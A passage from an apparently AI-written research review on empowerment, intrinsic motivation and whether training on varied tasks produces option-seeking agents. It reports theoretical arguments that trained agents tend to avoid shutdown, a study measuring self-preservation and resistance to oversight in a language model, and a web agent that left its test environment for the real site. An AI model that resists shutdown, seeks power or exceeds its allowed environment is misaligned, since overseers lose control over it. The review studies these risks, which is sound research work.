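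| DQN | Image showing agent and goal | New random goal each episode | Faster learning and better final performance |

The researchers tested each algorithm tuned to one goal at a time on all 167 possible goal cells, with five random seeds per goal, for a total of 835 runs per algorithm. They also tested REINFORCE in a noisy version of the grid, where the agent slipped sideways 20% of the time, and pre-training on five-step empowerment again made learning faster.

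Schneider and colleagues suggest that empowerment makes learning more stable, which would help least when the algorithm already controls noise well. They did not test this explanation, and it fits DQN poorly because DQN also has ways to control noise. Their discussion section credits pre-training with improving DQN's final performance, but their caption for the same results describes the differences for PPO and DQN as comparatively minor. The algorithms also differed in their inputs and in how often the goal changed, so the pattern in the table may not be due to the algorithms alone.

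The comparison with training from scratch favours the pre-trained agents in another way. With REINFORCE, pre-training took as many steps as fine-tuning, and its reward was calculated exactly, using complete knowledge of how the grid worked. Agents trained from scratch had neither the extra steps nor the benefit of that knowledge. The extra training is reasonable if one pre-trained network serves all 167 goals, but the experiment doesn't show that empowerment was the best use of those steps, because Schneider and colleagues did not pre-train any agent on curiosity, state entropy or walking to random cells.

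### Seeking control and using it on the spot

Schneider and colleagues compared two ways of using empowerment in pre-training. A *capacity-achieving* policy chooses actions in the proportions that maximise mutual information at the agent's current cell. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes these proportions, and a network learned to imitate them. A *capacity-maximising* policy, or empowerment maximiser, moves to cells where empowerment is high. Both learned faster than an agent trained from scratch, and the empowerment maximiser learned fastest.

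The likely reason is how much of the grid each policy lets the agent reach early in fine-tuning. In an open area, each of the five actions leads to a different cell, so the capacity-achieving policy uses all five equally often. This is a random walk, similar to what an untrained network does, and after 32 steps in open space it typically ends only about five cells from where it began. The empowerment maximiser instead goes to a well-connected part of the grid first. Schneider and colleagues also penalised policies for becoming too predictable, so the agent kept trying other moves, and from a central cell those moves lead towards more of the possible goals.

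This does not contradict Eysenbach and colleagues' theorem about the best starting behaviour, because their ideal agent follows one skill to the end and can cross the whole grid. A capacity-achieving policy draws a new action at every step and loses most of that reach. Schneider and colleagues leave open whether the theorem applies to policies without skills.

Central cells therefore helped these agents explore, but the experiment still doesn't test preparedness of position, the advantage of already being somewhere useful when the goal arrives. Each fine-tuning episode started from the usual starting states, even if the agent had learned in pre-training to go somewhere better. We can therefore learn something about the effect of pre-training from how fast the agent learned to reach the goal, but nothing about the advantage of starting from a better position.

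### Comparisons with curiosity and entropy

Larger studies have compared many pre-training objectives under the same conditions. The early reference point is *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. It tested eight methods on twelve tasks for three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robotic arm. Each agent trained without a task for up to two million steps, then had 100,000 steps to learn one.

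Three of the methods rewarded curiosity, two rewarded entropy, and the other three rewarded mutual information between skills and states. Laskin and colleagues call the last group competence-based, and it includes *Diversity Is All You Need*.

After two million steps of pre-training, the competence-based family did worse on average than the other two, and none of its members had the best mean score on any task. Even the best methods reached only 40 to 70 per cent of the score that ordinary training achieves with two million steps on the task itself. For agents that received exact coordinates instead of images, starting from an untrained network was competitive with most of the methods. In half of the 18 comparisons between shorter and longer pre-training, the longer version left results unchanged or made them worse.

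The ranking also depended on the body and on the length of pre-training. After only 100,000 steps, a competence-based method called APS led on all four tasks for the four-legged robot. It scored 664 on walking, compared with 265 for the best curiosity or entropy method and 229 without pre-training. But APS is partly an entropy method, because its reward includes a term for reaching unfamiliar states. The method from *Diversity Is All You Need* scored only 193 on walking. A follow-up study, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022), likewise reports that curiosity and entropy methods worked better for both legged robots, while competence-based methods and even random actions worked better for the arm.

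Part of the weakness of skill learning may come from how researchers use the skills afterwards. In the usual procedure, described in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025), the agent picks one skill and fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning therefore starts from a single specialised behaviour, whereas under Eysenbach and colleagues' theorem it should start from the average of all the skills. Laskin and colleagues also suspected that competence-based methods needed better fine-tuning strategies.

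The broadest recent comparison is by Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*. They tested 24 objectives from the same three families, using agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. These agents can practise a new task using the model's predictions. The tests covered 25 tasks for simulated bodies, a robotic arm in a kitchen and Craftax, a faster version of Crafter.

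Curiosity was the strongest family overall. When agents sensed their own joints directly, many of the skill-learning and empowerment objectives, which the paper groups as "competency", did better than random exploration. When agents had to learn from images, the competency family fell well behind, and in Craftax many of its members gave no benefit. Keller and colleagues suspect that the decoders used to estimate mutual information work poorly on images.

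The best result in Craftax came from *Never Give Up*, which rewards an agent for finding things that are new both in the current episode and in its whole life. After 500,000 steps of practice on the game's achievements, this agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one trained from scratch. The agent trained from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up.

This study tests an even narrower form of preparedness than the grid-world experiment. Before fine-tuning, Keller and colleagues discarded the policy and kept only the world model and the recorded experience, so an objective could score well only by having led the agent to informative experiences. Curiosity objectives are designed to do this. An empowerment maximiser that has found the middle of an arena has reason to stay there, although it may have little left to learn from the spot. The test does not count the position and skills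 it has worked on. Keller and colleagues acknowledge that planning with the learned skills might give their competency methods an advantage on long tasks.

The comparisons also provide little evidence about agents that seek empowerment. The competence-based methods in the 2021 benchmark do not reward agents for moving to states where more skills are available. Ji and colleagues' agent in Crafter sought such states, but it trained for 200 times as many steps as the Craftax agents and counted only its inventory as the outcome, so neither result can substitute for the other. For the learner, the evidence so far favours curiosity over skill learning, especially from images. The value of seeking empowerment remains largely untested outside a small grid.

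### Players of an alchemy game

People often explore without an assigned goal, so their behaviour might show whether they look for options. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) studied 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*, who made about 4.7 million moves. A player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time, such as fire and earth to make lava. There are 720 elements to discover, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. The average player tried 158 combinations and ended with 51 elements.

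The researchers defined an element's empowerment as the number of other elements it can help make. "Human" can help make 83, and "alien" only one. This measure is a count rather than a channel capacity, and it includes combinations with elements the player may not have yet. The game also leaves out the hardest part of keeping options open, because elements never run out and making one never prevents the player from making another.

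Players do not know the full list of recipes, so Brändle and colleagues estimated what players might expect. They trained neural networks on part of the list, using representations of the elements' names learned from Wikipedia articles, and used the networks to predict the remaining recipes. They then tested how well several models distinguished the combination a player chose from a random one the player could have tried.

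The best model in the main comparison combined empowerment with uncertainty, a preference for elements the player had seldom used. The coefficients were 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for uncertainty. A coefficient of 0.38 means that each extra unit of the empowerment score multiplies the odds of a choice by about 1.46. Players also tended to reuse elements from their latest moves, a habit with a much larger coefficient of 1.76. When the researchers accounted for this habit, the empowerment coefficient was similar, at 0.40.

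A simpler explanation is that players wanted their combinations to work. A combination that fails cannot lead to anything, so a player who only seeks success will also seem to prefer empowering combinations. Brändle and colleagues therefore compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failed choices only with failed ones. Using the true recipes, they found an empowerment coefficient of 0.08, which means each unit of empowerment multiplies the odds of choosing a combination by 1.08. Another analysis, which controlled for the predicted chance of success, gave a coefficient of 0.12. The preference remained, but success explains part of the larger figure.

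An experiment tested whether players needed to understand what the elements were. 97 people played *Tiny Alchemy*, which had ordinary names and pictures, and 98 played *Tiny Pixels*, which had the same recipes but nonsense names and scrambled pictures. The empowerment coefficient was 0.30 in *Tiny Alchemy* and −0.05 in *Tiny Pixels*, and players found an average of 89 elements in the first game and 28 in the second. People seem to have used their knowledge of the world to guess which elements would be useful, which they could not do once the names meant nothing.

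Brändle and colleagues also ran simulated players for 200 moves each. A player guided by empowerment found more elements than people did, while one guided by uncertainty did only slightly better than chance. But the empowerment player knew all the true recipes, so the comparison doesn't show that people would have done better by caring more about empowerment. Discovering elements is also very close to what this empowerment score measures. No player received an unexpected final task, such as making glass in as few moves as possible, to test whether the collected elements had prepared them for it.

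### Children and adults in Crafter

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, let 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults play a slightly simplified version of Crafter for up to 20 minutes. The players had no stated goal and saw no score. The researchers compared them with four groups of 13 artificial agents. One group trained on entropy, one on novelty as a form of information gain, and one on the game's achievements, while the fourth acted at random. No group trained on empowerment because it takes too much computation.

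Adults who unlocked more achievements also scored higher on entropy, information gain and empowerment. Among children, the relationship was statistically significant only for entropy and empowerment. The adults scored higher than all the trained agents on all three measures, although the agents had trained for a million steps and the adults took an average of about 2,700 actions. However, the adults already knew what trees and axes are for when they started.

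Part of this result is unsurprising because of how Lidayan and colleagues measured empowerment. They calculated one-step empowerment from each player's own history, treating the results of untried actions as unpredictable, and added up the values for all states. A player who has learned to make a pickaxe has visited more states and knows the results of more actions, so the total is higher. The total therefore measures how much control a player has discovered, and unlocking achievements is one of the main ways to discover it. It can also keep rising while the player has very few options in their current position.

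### Options as an end or as a means

These correlations could come from people who value having options, but also from people who find options useful for getting something else they want. In the alchemy experiments, for example, players of the original game were unpaid, while players of *Tiny Alchemy* earned money for each new element. The empowerment coefficients were similar, at 0.38 for the unpaid players and 0.30 for the paid ones. Making "human" early can help paid players earn more later, even if they don't value options for their own sake.

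Brändle and colleagues name private goals as another possible explanation. Someone who has decided to make chicken soup will follow a different path from someone who wants a solar cell, and many such paths pass through the elements with the most uses. Lidayan and colleagues found some support for this when they recorded what players said to themselves. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who more often stated goals, such as wanting to get a tree, also unlocked more achievements per episode, with a correlation of 0.80. That figure is very uncertain with only ten children, and those who were doing well may simply have had more plans to talk about.

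The artificial agents show most clearly that scores can mislead about motives, because their rewards are known. Agents rewarded for novelty scored higher on empowerment than the children did, although they were not rewarded for empowerment. Agents rewarded for entropy scored lower on entropy than the other trained agents. Lidayan and colleagues attribute this to different definitions of a state. The agents worked with everything on the screen, while the researchers' measure covered mainly the player's inventory and the object in front of the player.

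In Brändle and colleagues' alchemy game, players' choices reflected elements' future uses, and success, novelty and recent use did not fully explain this pattern. It disappeared when players could not guess those uses. Testing whether people want options for their own sake would require making the options worthless. For example, an experimenter could announce that the next move is the last and offer a choice between making "human" and making "alien". A player who values options only as a means would then prefer the element with 83 uses only if they liked it for some other reason.

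## Whether training on many tasks selects for empowerment-like behaviour

An agent may learn to gather keys, tools or money because they help with its tasks, even if nobody rewards it for having options. If this happens reliably, training on varied tasks would produce agents that behave much like empowerment maximisers. Klyubin and colleagues' evolutionary hypothesis has the same structure, with survival and reproduction in place of a task reward.

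A related claim in AI safety is instrumental convergence, the idea that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and its own survival. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. An agent with such a goal would behave well during training because it expects its supervisors to penalise anything else, so it would get high reward and keep the goal. The hypothesis about varied tasks requires only that agents get more reward if they gain general means before they know their task, so it could apply even to agents that don't reason about their supervisors.

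### What a hidden task rewards

Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference*, describe meta-learning for reinforcement learning agents, or meta-reinforcement learning, as a problem with one hidden variable. At the start of each episode, chance draws a task w with probability p(w). The task stays fixed, and the agent can see everything except which task it is. Training looks for the policy π with the highest average return:

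max over π of Σ p(w) · (average return of π on task w)

The agent's *belief* is the probability it should give to each task, given what it has seen so far. Suppose the task is to find a reward that is equally likely to be in any of twelve cells. After visiting three cells and finding nothing, the agent should give each of the other nine a probability of 1/9. Humplik and colleagues show that the best policy needs only the current state and this belief as inputs.

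Now suppose that nothing reveals the task until a certain moment, when the agent learns it completely. Before that moment, the belief is simply p(w), and the agent has to behave in the same way whatever the task is. If the agent is in state s when it learns the task, its best return from there is V_w(s). The early part of its behaviour therefore earns

average over s of [Σ p(w) V_w(s)] − cost of getting there

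The term in square brackets is the expected optimal value of s over the distribution of training tasks. The formula does not include capacity. A task that never appears in training has zero weight, so being ready for it adds nothing to the value of s.

In many problems, the agent can also act to find out the task sooner. Humplik and colleagues trained agents on 100 tasks, tested them on 1,000 others, and report that the agents discovered the best possible search strategy. Such agents gather information, which is different from gaining options. For example, reading a map can change an agent's belief about where the reward is without increasing the number of cells it can reach.

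### A key that costs something

Suppose an agent passes a key on its way into a building and cannot come back for it. Picking up the key reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. Once inside, the agent learns its task and gets a reward of 1 if it completes it. A fraction p of the tasks require going through a locked door, and the agent can complete the rest without the key. The key raises the number of cells the agent can reach from 8 to 16, so the agent's empowerment rises from 3 bits to 4.

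An agent that takes the key completes every task and earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, where 0.1 is the deduction for taking the key. Without the key, it fails the tasks behind the door and earns 1 − p on average, where p is the share of tasks behind the door. Training therefore favours taking the key only if p is above 0.1.

| Share of tasks that need the key | Return without it | Return with it | Best policy for the tasks | Empowerment maximiser |
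|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.90 | Leave it | Takes it |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.90 | Leave it | Takes it |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | Either | Takes it |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.90 | Take it | Takes it |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 | Take it | Takes it |

An empowerment maximiser takes the key to gain the extra bit, even if no task requires the key. If taking the key also loses it 0.1 units of reward, it still takes the key whenever it values a bit at more than that. Its choice does not depend on the fraction p.

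If the goal is equally likely to be any of the sixteen cells, half the tasks need the key, and both agents take it. An agent trained on evenly spread tasks can therefore look exactly like an empowerment maximiser. Training separate agents with different values of p in the same building would help show whether training selects for empowerment or for expected optimal value. If it selects for expected optimal value, agents trained with p below 0.1 should not take the key.

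An agent that does not know p should use its average estimate. If it thinks p is equally likely to be 0 or 0.3, the average is 0.15, and it should take the key. Uncertainty can therefore lead an agent to acquire resources that turn out to be useless. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) goes further, arguing that in idealised agents that reason by probability, power-seeking can come from a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open, as well as from the usefulness of power for earning reward. Under the hidden-task objective, though, information and options matter only because they raise the return, so an agent that knows what the key opens and that no task requires it has no reason to take it.

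### Tasks stated at the outset

If the agent can read its task on a notice at the entrance, it can take the key only when the task requires it. It then earns 1 − 0.1p on average, where p is the probability that the task requires the key. With p at 50%, this is 0.95, compared with 0.90 for an agent that must decide before it knows the task. With p at 5%, the agent that reads the notice takes the key in one episode out of twenty.

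This agent still has to learn how to pick up the key, open the door and reach cells on both sides. If the tasks send it to all sixteen cells, its effective empowerment can reach 4 bits, with the task acting as the code that selects a behaviour. But it never picks up a key that its task doesn't require. Training on many stated tasks can therefore give an agent a lot of control without giving it any tendency to seek control. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), meta-reinforcement learning differs from ordinary training on many tasks only in whether the agent knows the task.

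The distinction is less sharp for long tasks, because the agent may not know at the start everything a stated task will require. An agent told to repair a house does not know which pipes will leak, so it may be worth bringing a full toolbox, for the same reason as taking the key.

### Conditions for a general drive

For training on many tasks to produce a general tendency to seek control, five conditions have to hold:

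1. The task is hidden while the agent makes choices with lasting effects.
2. The tasks differ in what they need.
3. The episode is long enough for training to credit the early choice with the later payoff.
4. The optimisation finds the policy.
5. What the agent learns carries over to new situations as a drive to gain options, and not as a habit tied to particular objects.

An objection to the condition about hidden tasks is that training often states the task and resets the world after each episode, so there is nothing to prepare for. Robots that work in the same home for months are an exception. *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (2024) considers a robot that receives one task at a time in a home that is never reset. If the robot has time before its next task, it can rearrange the home so that later tasks take less effort, which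 the paper calls preparation. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) gives an example in which a robot that considers only its current task puts a white block in a blue area, then has to move it again when the next task requires that area. A robot that considers future tasks moves the block straight to the white area, which takes slightly more effort during the current task.

*Courteous Anticipation* (2026) reports that such foresight reduced total costs by 10.4% in a simulated home with two robots and by 20.5% in a restaurant with three, compared with planning only for the current task. Compared with robots that looked ahead only to their own future tasks, the savings were 4.5% and 6.7%. Preparing for hidden tasks can therefore reduce total costs, but these planners had a built-in estimate of future costs, so the results do not show that training would produce the same behaviour without one.

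Even with a hidden task, the agent may be able to wait until it learns the task and then go back for the key. If going back carries a penalty of 0.5, the average penalty for waiting is 0.5p, so taking the key in advance is worthwhile only if p is above 0.2, twice the original threshold. If the penalty for going back is no larger than the penalty for taking the key at the start, the agent never gains by preparing.

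Variety matters because an agent can meet a need shared by all its tasks with a fixed routine. An agent trained on a thousand tasks that all require the same key learns to fetch that key, just as it would from one task. Suppose instead that there are ten locked doors, each needed by 5% of the tasks, and that taking any key reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. None of the individual keys is worth taking, but a master key with the same penalty is, because half the tasks need one of the doors. Varied tasks can therefore favour general means over specialised ones. However, adding hundreds of tasks doesn't necessarily add this kind of variety, and the master key would still be useless to an agent whose tasks never involved a locked door.

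The reward from preparation also comes late, and reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps counts as 0.37, so p has to be above 0.27 for the key to be worth taking. After 230 steps the reward counts as less than 0.1, and the key isn't worth taking even if every task requires it. An agent trained this way may ignore preparations that would increase its total reward over its whole life.

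The best policy may also be hard to find. An agent that has never used a key gains nothing by carrying one. Suppose it picks up the key by chance and uses it successfully in a fraction u of the tasks that require it. Taking the key then raises its return only if p·u is above 0.1. With p at 50%, u must be above 20%. Below that, training discourages the agent from picking up the key, and it may stop doing so before it has learned what the key is for.

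### A drive or a habit

An agent that learned to collect keys in training may be seeking control or may only have learned to collect keys. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested agents in a maze with keys and chests, where opening a chest used up one key and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agents kept collecting keys, including more than they could use. The paper describes them as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

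Training on a single stated reward was therefore enough to make agents collect more keys than they could use. But this was not empowerment-seeking in a general sense. Once an agent has a key for every chest, an extra key doesn't let it open any more chests, so it adds to empowerment only if the number of keys in the inventory counts as part of the outcome.

More varied training can correct such habits. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents collected apples in a world with monsters and could pick up shields for protection. A monster that hit a shielded agent was destroyed along with the shield. When tested for 200 steps, agents trained in 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained in 200-step episodes. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced times when no monsters were left, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained in 200-step episodes.

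Training on varied tasks can either create or remove a tendency to gather means, depending on whether the habit reduces reward in those tasks. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares an agent that values only chests with one that also values keys for their own sake. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two agents behave almost identically. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that values keys makes long detours to collect them, so it opens chests later and gets less reward.

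New objects would help distinguish between the possibilities. The table shows what three kinds of agent would do in the building if they knew what each object did and had to give up 0.1 for it.

| Object offered | Agent with a key habit | Agent with a drive for options | Agent that does what is best for its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key that opens nothing | Takes it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| A ladder to eight cells that no task needs | Leaves it | Takes it | Leaves it |
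| A ladder to eight cells that half the tasks need | Leaves it | Takes it | Takes it |

No published study appears to have run this test or measured the empowerment of agents trained on hidden tasks. The available evidence comes from experiments and proofs that each cover part of the hypothesis.

### Searching for the best reward

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) asked which reward functions would evolve in animals that have to learn during their lives. They tried many reward functions. Each agent learned during its lifetime to maximise the one it was given, and they measured its fitness by how much it ate. They then kept the reward function whose agents had the highest average fitness across a set of environments.

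In one experiment, the agent lived on a 6 by 6 grid with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. The boxes' positions changed only between lifetimes. In the version most relevant to preparation, the agent lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000.

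Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave the agent 0.3 or 0.5 for having just eaten, depending on the boxes, and −0.05 in most other situations. When the agent had just opened a box but had not eaten, the penalty was only −0.01. This small difference led agents to "play" with the boxes before there was any food. By the time food appeared, they had learned how to reach and open each box, and over their lives they ate more than agents with the best reward based on eating alone.

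The outer search thus favoured practice whose benefits came much later, even though fitness counted only food. But it did not maximise control over the boxes. Some other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open more often than the best one did, and these agents ate less because they did not take the time to eat after opening a box. Similarly, agents learn to leave the key behind when too few training tasks require it.

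The agents became better prepared as learners because they knew how to reach and open the boxes, but they did not have to choose between a position with many options and one with few. The environments differed only in where the boxes were. Every agent needed to open boxes to eat, so the experiment does not test whether varied needs produce a general drive.

In a second experiment, the best reward function favoured novelty. An agent searched three corridors for a worm, which moved to the end of another corridor each time the agent ate it. The agent could not see the worm from a distance, and its model of the world wrongly predicted that food was likely to reappear where the agent had found it before. When rewarded only for eating, the agent ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, because it usually got stuck. An agent acting at random ate 61. The best reward function put a weight of 0.989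 on actions the agent had not tried recently and 0.147 on eating, and the agent using it ate 409 worms.

Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of such rewards is to make up for an agent's limitations, such as a short life or a poor model of the world. They quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent that understood the world perfectly would do best by maximising its number of descendants, while an agent with a poorer understanding benefits from valuing intermediate things, such as food. If this is right, a more capable agent may have less need for a built-in drive to gain control, because it could work out for itself when a key is worth taking.

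*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) later replaced Singh and colleagues' near-exhaustive search with a method that adjusts the reward gradually during training. It reports that curiosity emerged when it helped with the tasks the agent trained on. The earlier search could not have discovered a reward for empowerment, because Singh and colleagues chose the reward's inputs in advance: hunger and the state of the boxes in one experiment, and hunger and how recently the agent had tried an action in the other.

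### An explicit reward for future tasks

In an experiment in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) rewarded agents directly for expected optimal value. They wanted agents to complete a task without unnecessary damage, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. In effect, they told the agent that an unknown second task would follow in the same room. Breaking the vase would then count against the agent because the agent could no longer put flowers in it.

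The agent received its usual reward plus an extra reward for being ready for the second task. Leaving aside a factor for the chance that the current task is over, the extra reward in state s is

β Σ F(i) · average of γ^N_i(s)

Here F(i) is the probability of future task i, N_i(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from state s, and β sets how much future tasks count. Krakovna and colleagues gave every possible goal state the same probability. With γ at 0.99, a goal 10 steps away contributes 0.90 times its probability, and a goal the agent can no longer reach contributes nothing.

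They tested the agents in small grid worlds. In one, the shortest route led through a vase. In another, the agent had to move a box out of its way and could push it either into a corner, where it would be stuck, or to the side. A third had two boxes and two coins to collect. A fourth was a restaurant where a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi toward a customer, who would eat it if it reached the end. The agent had no task involving the sushi.

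| Extra reward | Vase: side effects | Box: side effects | Two boxes and coins: side effects | Sushi: interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Future tasks, estimated by a network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Future tasks still possible by default, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks still possible by default, estimated | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.05 |

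With the exact reward for future tasks, the agent avoided all the side effects, but it took the sushi off the belt before the customer could eat it, because some future task might have involved the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues solved this by giving the agent credit only for future tasks that would still have been possible if it had done nothing, so it had nothing to gain by saving the sushi.

A simplified example in the paper shows how little it takes to create such an incentive. An agent is in state A and can stay there or move to state B, from which it cannot return. By default it moves to B. The extra reward favours staying in A if

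F(A) > (1 − γ) F(B)

With γ at 0.99, the agent should stay in A if A is more than a hundredth as likely as B to be the future goal. Staying delays the agent only briefly if the goal turns out to be B, so even an unlikely task can justify it. If A is never the goal, the agent should move to B, but an empowerment maximiser would still stay, because it has one bit of empowerment in A and none in B.

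Krakovna and colleagues also point out that empowerment does not change when an agent exchanges one option for another. If an agent saves the sushi but breaks the vase, it may be able to reach as many states as before. The comparison with doing nothing detects the loss of the vase, but a plain reward for equally likely future tasks might not, because the tasks gained could balance the tasks lost.

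These agents preserved options without any reward for empowerment, but they never faced a second task. The researchers calculated the value of future tasks and added it to the reward during the current one. The experiment therefore shows what this objective favours, but not whether an agent would learn to preserve options from actual sequences of tasks. The researchers also set β as high as they could without making the agent fail its current task. In ordinary training, the importance of future options would depend on how often later tasks used them and how much those tasks were worth.

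### Goals that fit the training

A theoretical result suggests that agents might try to keep their options open even without training on varied tasks. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) starts from the fact that training does not completely determine which goal an agent learns. In the video game CoinRun, agents trained with a coin at the end of every level may learn to reach the coin or to reach the end of the level, because both goals fit the training equally well. When researchers moved the coin, an agent ignored it and ran to the end.

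Krakovna and Kramar consider a trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. If it carries on, there are n states it can reach and keep returning to. Suppose shutting down is best under the goal the agent has learned. Swapping the reward for shutting down with the reward for one of the n states makes avoiding shutdown best, because the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly by carrying on. None of these states occurred in training, so the new goal fits the training as well as the old one.

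Each goal that favours shutdown therefore corresponds to n goals that favour avoiding it. If all goals that fit the training are equally likely, the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n + 1), which is 90% for nine states. The proof relies on a more general theorem from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022). That theorem requires that changing the goal can redirect the agent's decision rule from one choice to another, and that there are more ways to redirect it towards the choice that keeps options open than away from it. The agent does not have to act optimally.

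The assumptions behind the percentage matter more than the percentage itself. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the goals consistent with its training, that later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, and that the agent can no longer reach any state it saw in training. They also assume that no state has a negative reward. If some did, an agent that kept running could incur the same penalty repeatedly, which would make shutting down more attractive. *The Veto Variable* (2026) rightly describes the result as analytic rather than experimental.

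The argument also doesn't depend on how many tasks the agent trained on. Training on varied tasks would normally take the agent to more states, leaving fewer where training had not constrained its goal. This makes it harder to meet the assumption that the new situation has nothing in common with training. The result is therefore a separate reason to expect agents to keep their options open, and does not support the hypothesis that varied tasks teach them to do so.

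Philosophers disagree about how much such theorems can predict. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish a form of instrumental convergence strong enough to show that AI systems would disempower humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power is useful for many goals, but points out that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by how much power they give, as with the two rooms that each contained goals the other lacked. According to the paper, predictions should be better when agents have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since an agent that can do almost anything gives up very little.

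### Empowerment in language-model agents

Some researchers have measured empowerment in agents that trained on an enormous range of material. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, studied language models that browse websites, use software tools and play simple games. Their method, EELMA, estimates effective empowerment from records of what the agent saw and did:

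1. A language model converts each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation get similar lists.
2. A network learns to score how well the current observation predicts an observation at a random later time.
3. The network also learns to score the prediction when it knows the agent's action.
4. The average difference between the two scores is the estimate of how much the action tells about the future.

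Song and colleagues compared their estimates of effective empowerment with more directly calculated values on a small grid and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and found rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. Empowerment also rose and fell with performance. When they stopped agents from writing out their reasoning before acting, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

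They then tested four older models, including GPT-4o and o3, on copies of real websites. For three kinds of site, empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with average reward on the assigned tasks. There was no clear relationship on shopping tasks, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. Across all four kinds of site, the correlation was only 0.39.

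Some of the exceptions show that an agent can have empowerment that its task does not require. On a copy of the discussion site Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment in 41% of its attempts, often for the real Reddit. This gave it access to many more pages and a fairly high empowerment score, but it did badly on the tasks. In a customer-service test that all the models nearly always failed, smaller models had higher empowerment scores because they invented invalid commands that produced a variety of error messages.

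All these agents received a stated task. Their scores also depended on the variety of those tasks, since an agent that always took the same action in the same situation would have an effective empowerment of zero. The correlations therefore show that agents better at assigned tasks often have more control, but not that they seek it or that training on many tasks taught them to seek it.

A test with a password comes closer to the key example. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. True empowerment cannot be negative, so the second figure reflects an error in the estimate. The login gave the agent access to much more of the site,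 but its tasks also required that access, and its instructions included the address of the page with the passwords. An agent trying only to complete its tasks would also have logged in. Song and colleagues caution that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent is power-seeking.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) measured how often the language model OLMo-3 expressed behaviour such as self-preservation, resource acquisition or resistance to oversight at different points in its training. The rate was 25.0% before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, rose to 46.1% after about 200 steps, and fell to 11.8% by the end. In a preliminary comparison for a 32-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 35.5% before this training to 22.4% afterwards. Each problem in this kind of training is normally stated at the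 start, so the model has little reason to gather means in advance. That fits the low final rate but does not explain the early rise.

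## Proposals to maximise a human's empowerment

Like an agent with a hidden task, an assistant may not know the goal of the person it is helping. A kitchen robot, for example, may not know what the cook is planning to make. Several researchers have proposed that such an assistant should maximise the person's empowerment instead of its own. The channel then runs from the person's actions to later states of the world, and the assistant is part of the environment in between. A robot that unlocks a door for someone raises that person's empowerment even if the robot cannot fit through the door.

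### Guessing the goal or adding options

The main alternative to maximising a person's empowerment is to infer their goal and act on it. In an assistance game, a formal model from 2016, a person and an assistant share one reward function, but only the person knows it. The assistant watches what the person does, works out which goals would explain it, and helps with the most likely ones. This can go wrong if the right goal is not among the candidates, or if people pursue their goals in ways the assistant doesn't expect.

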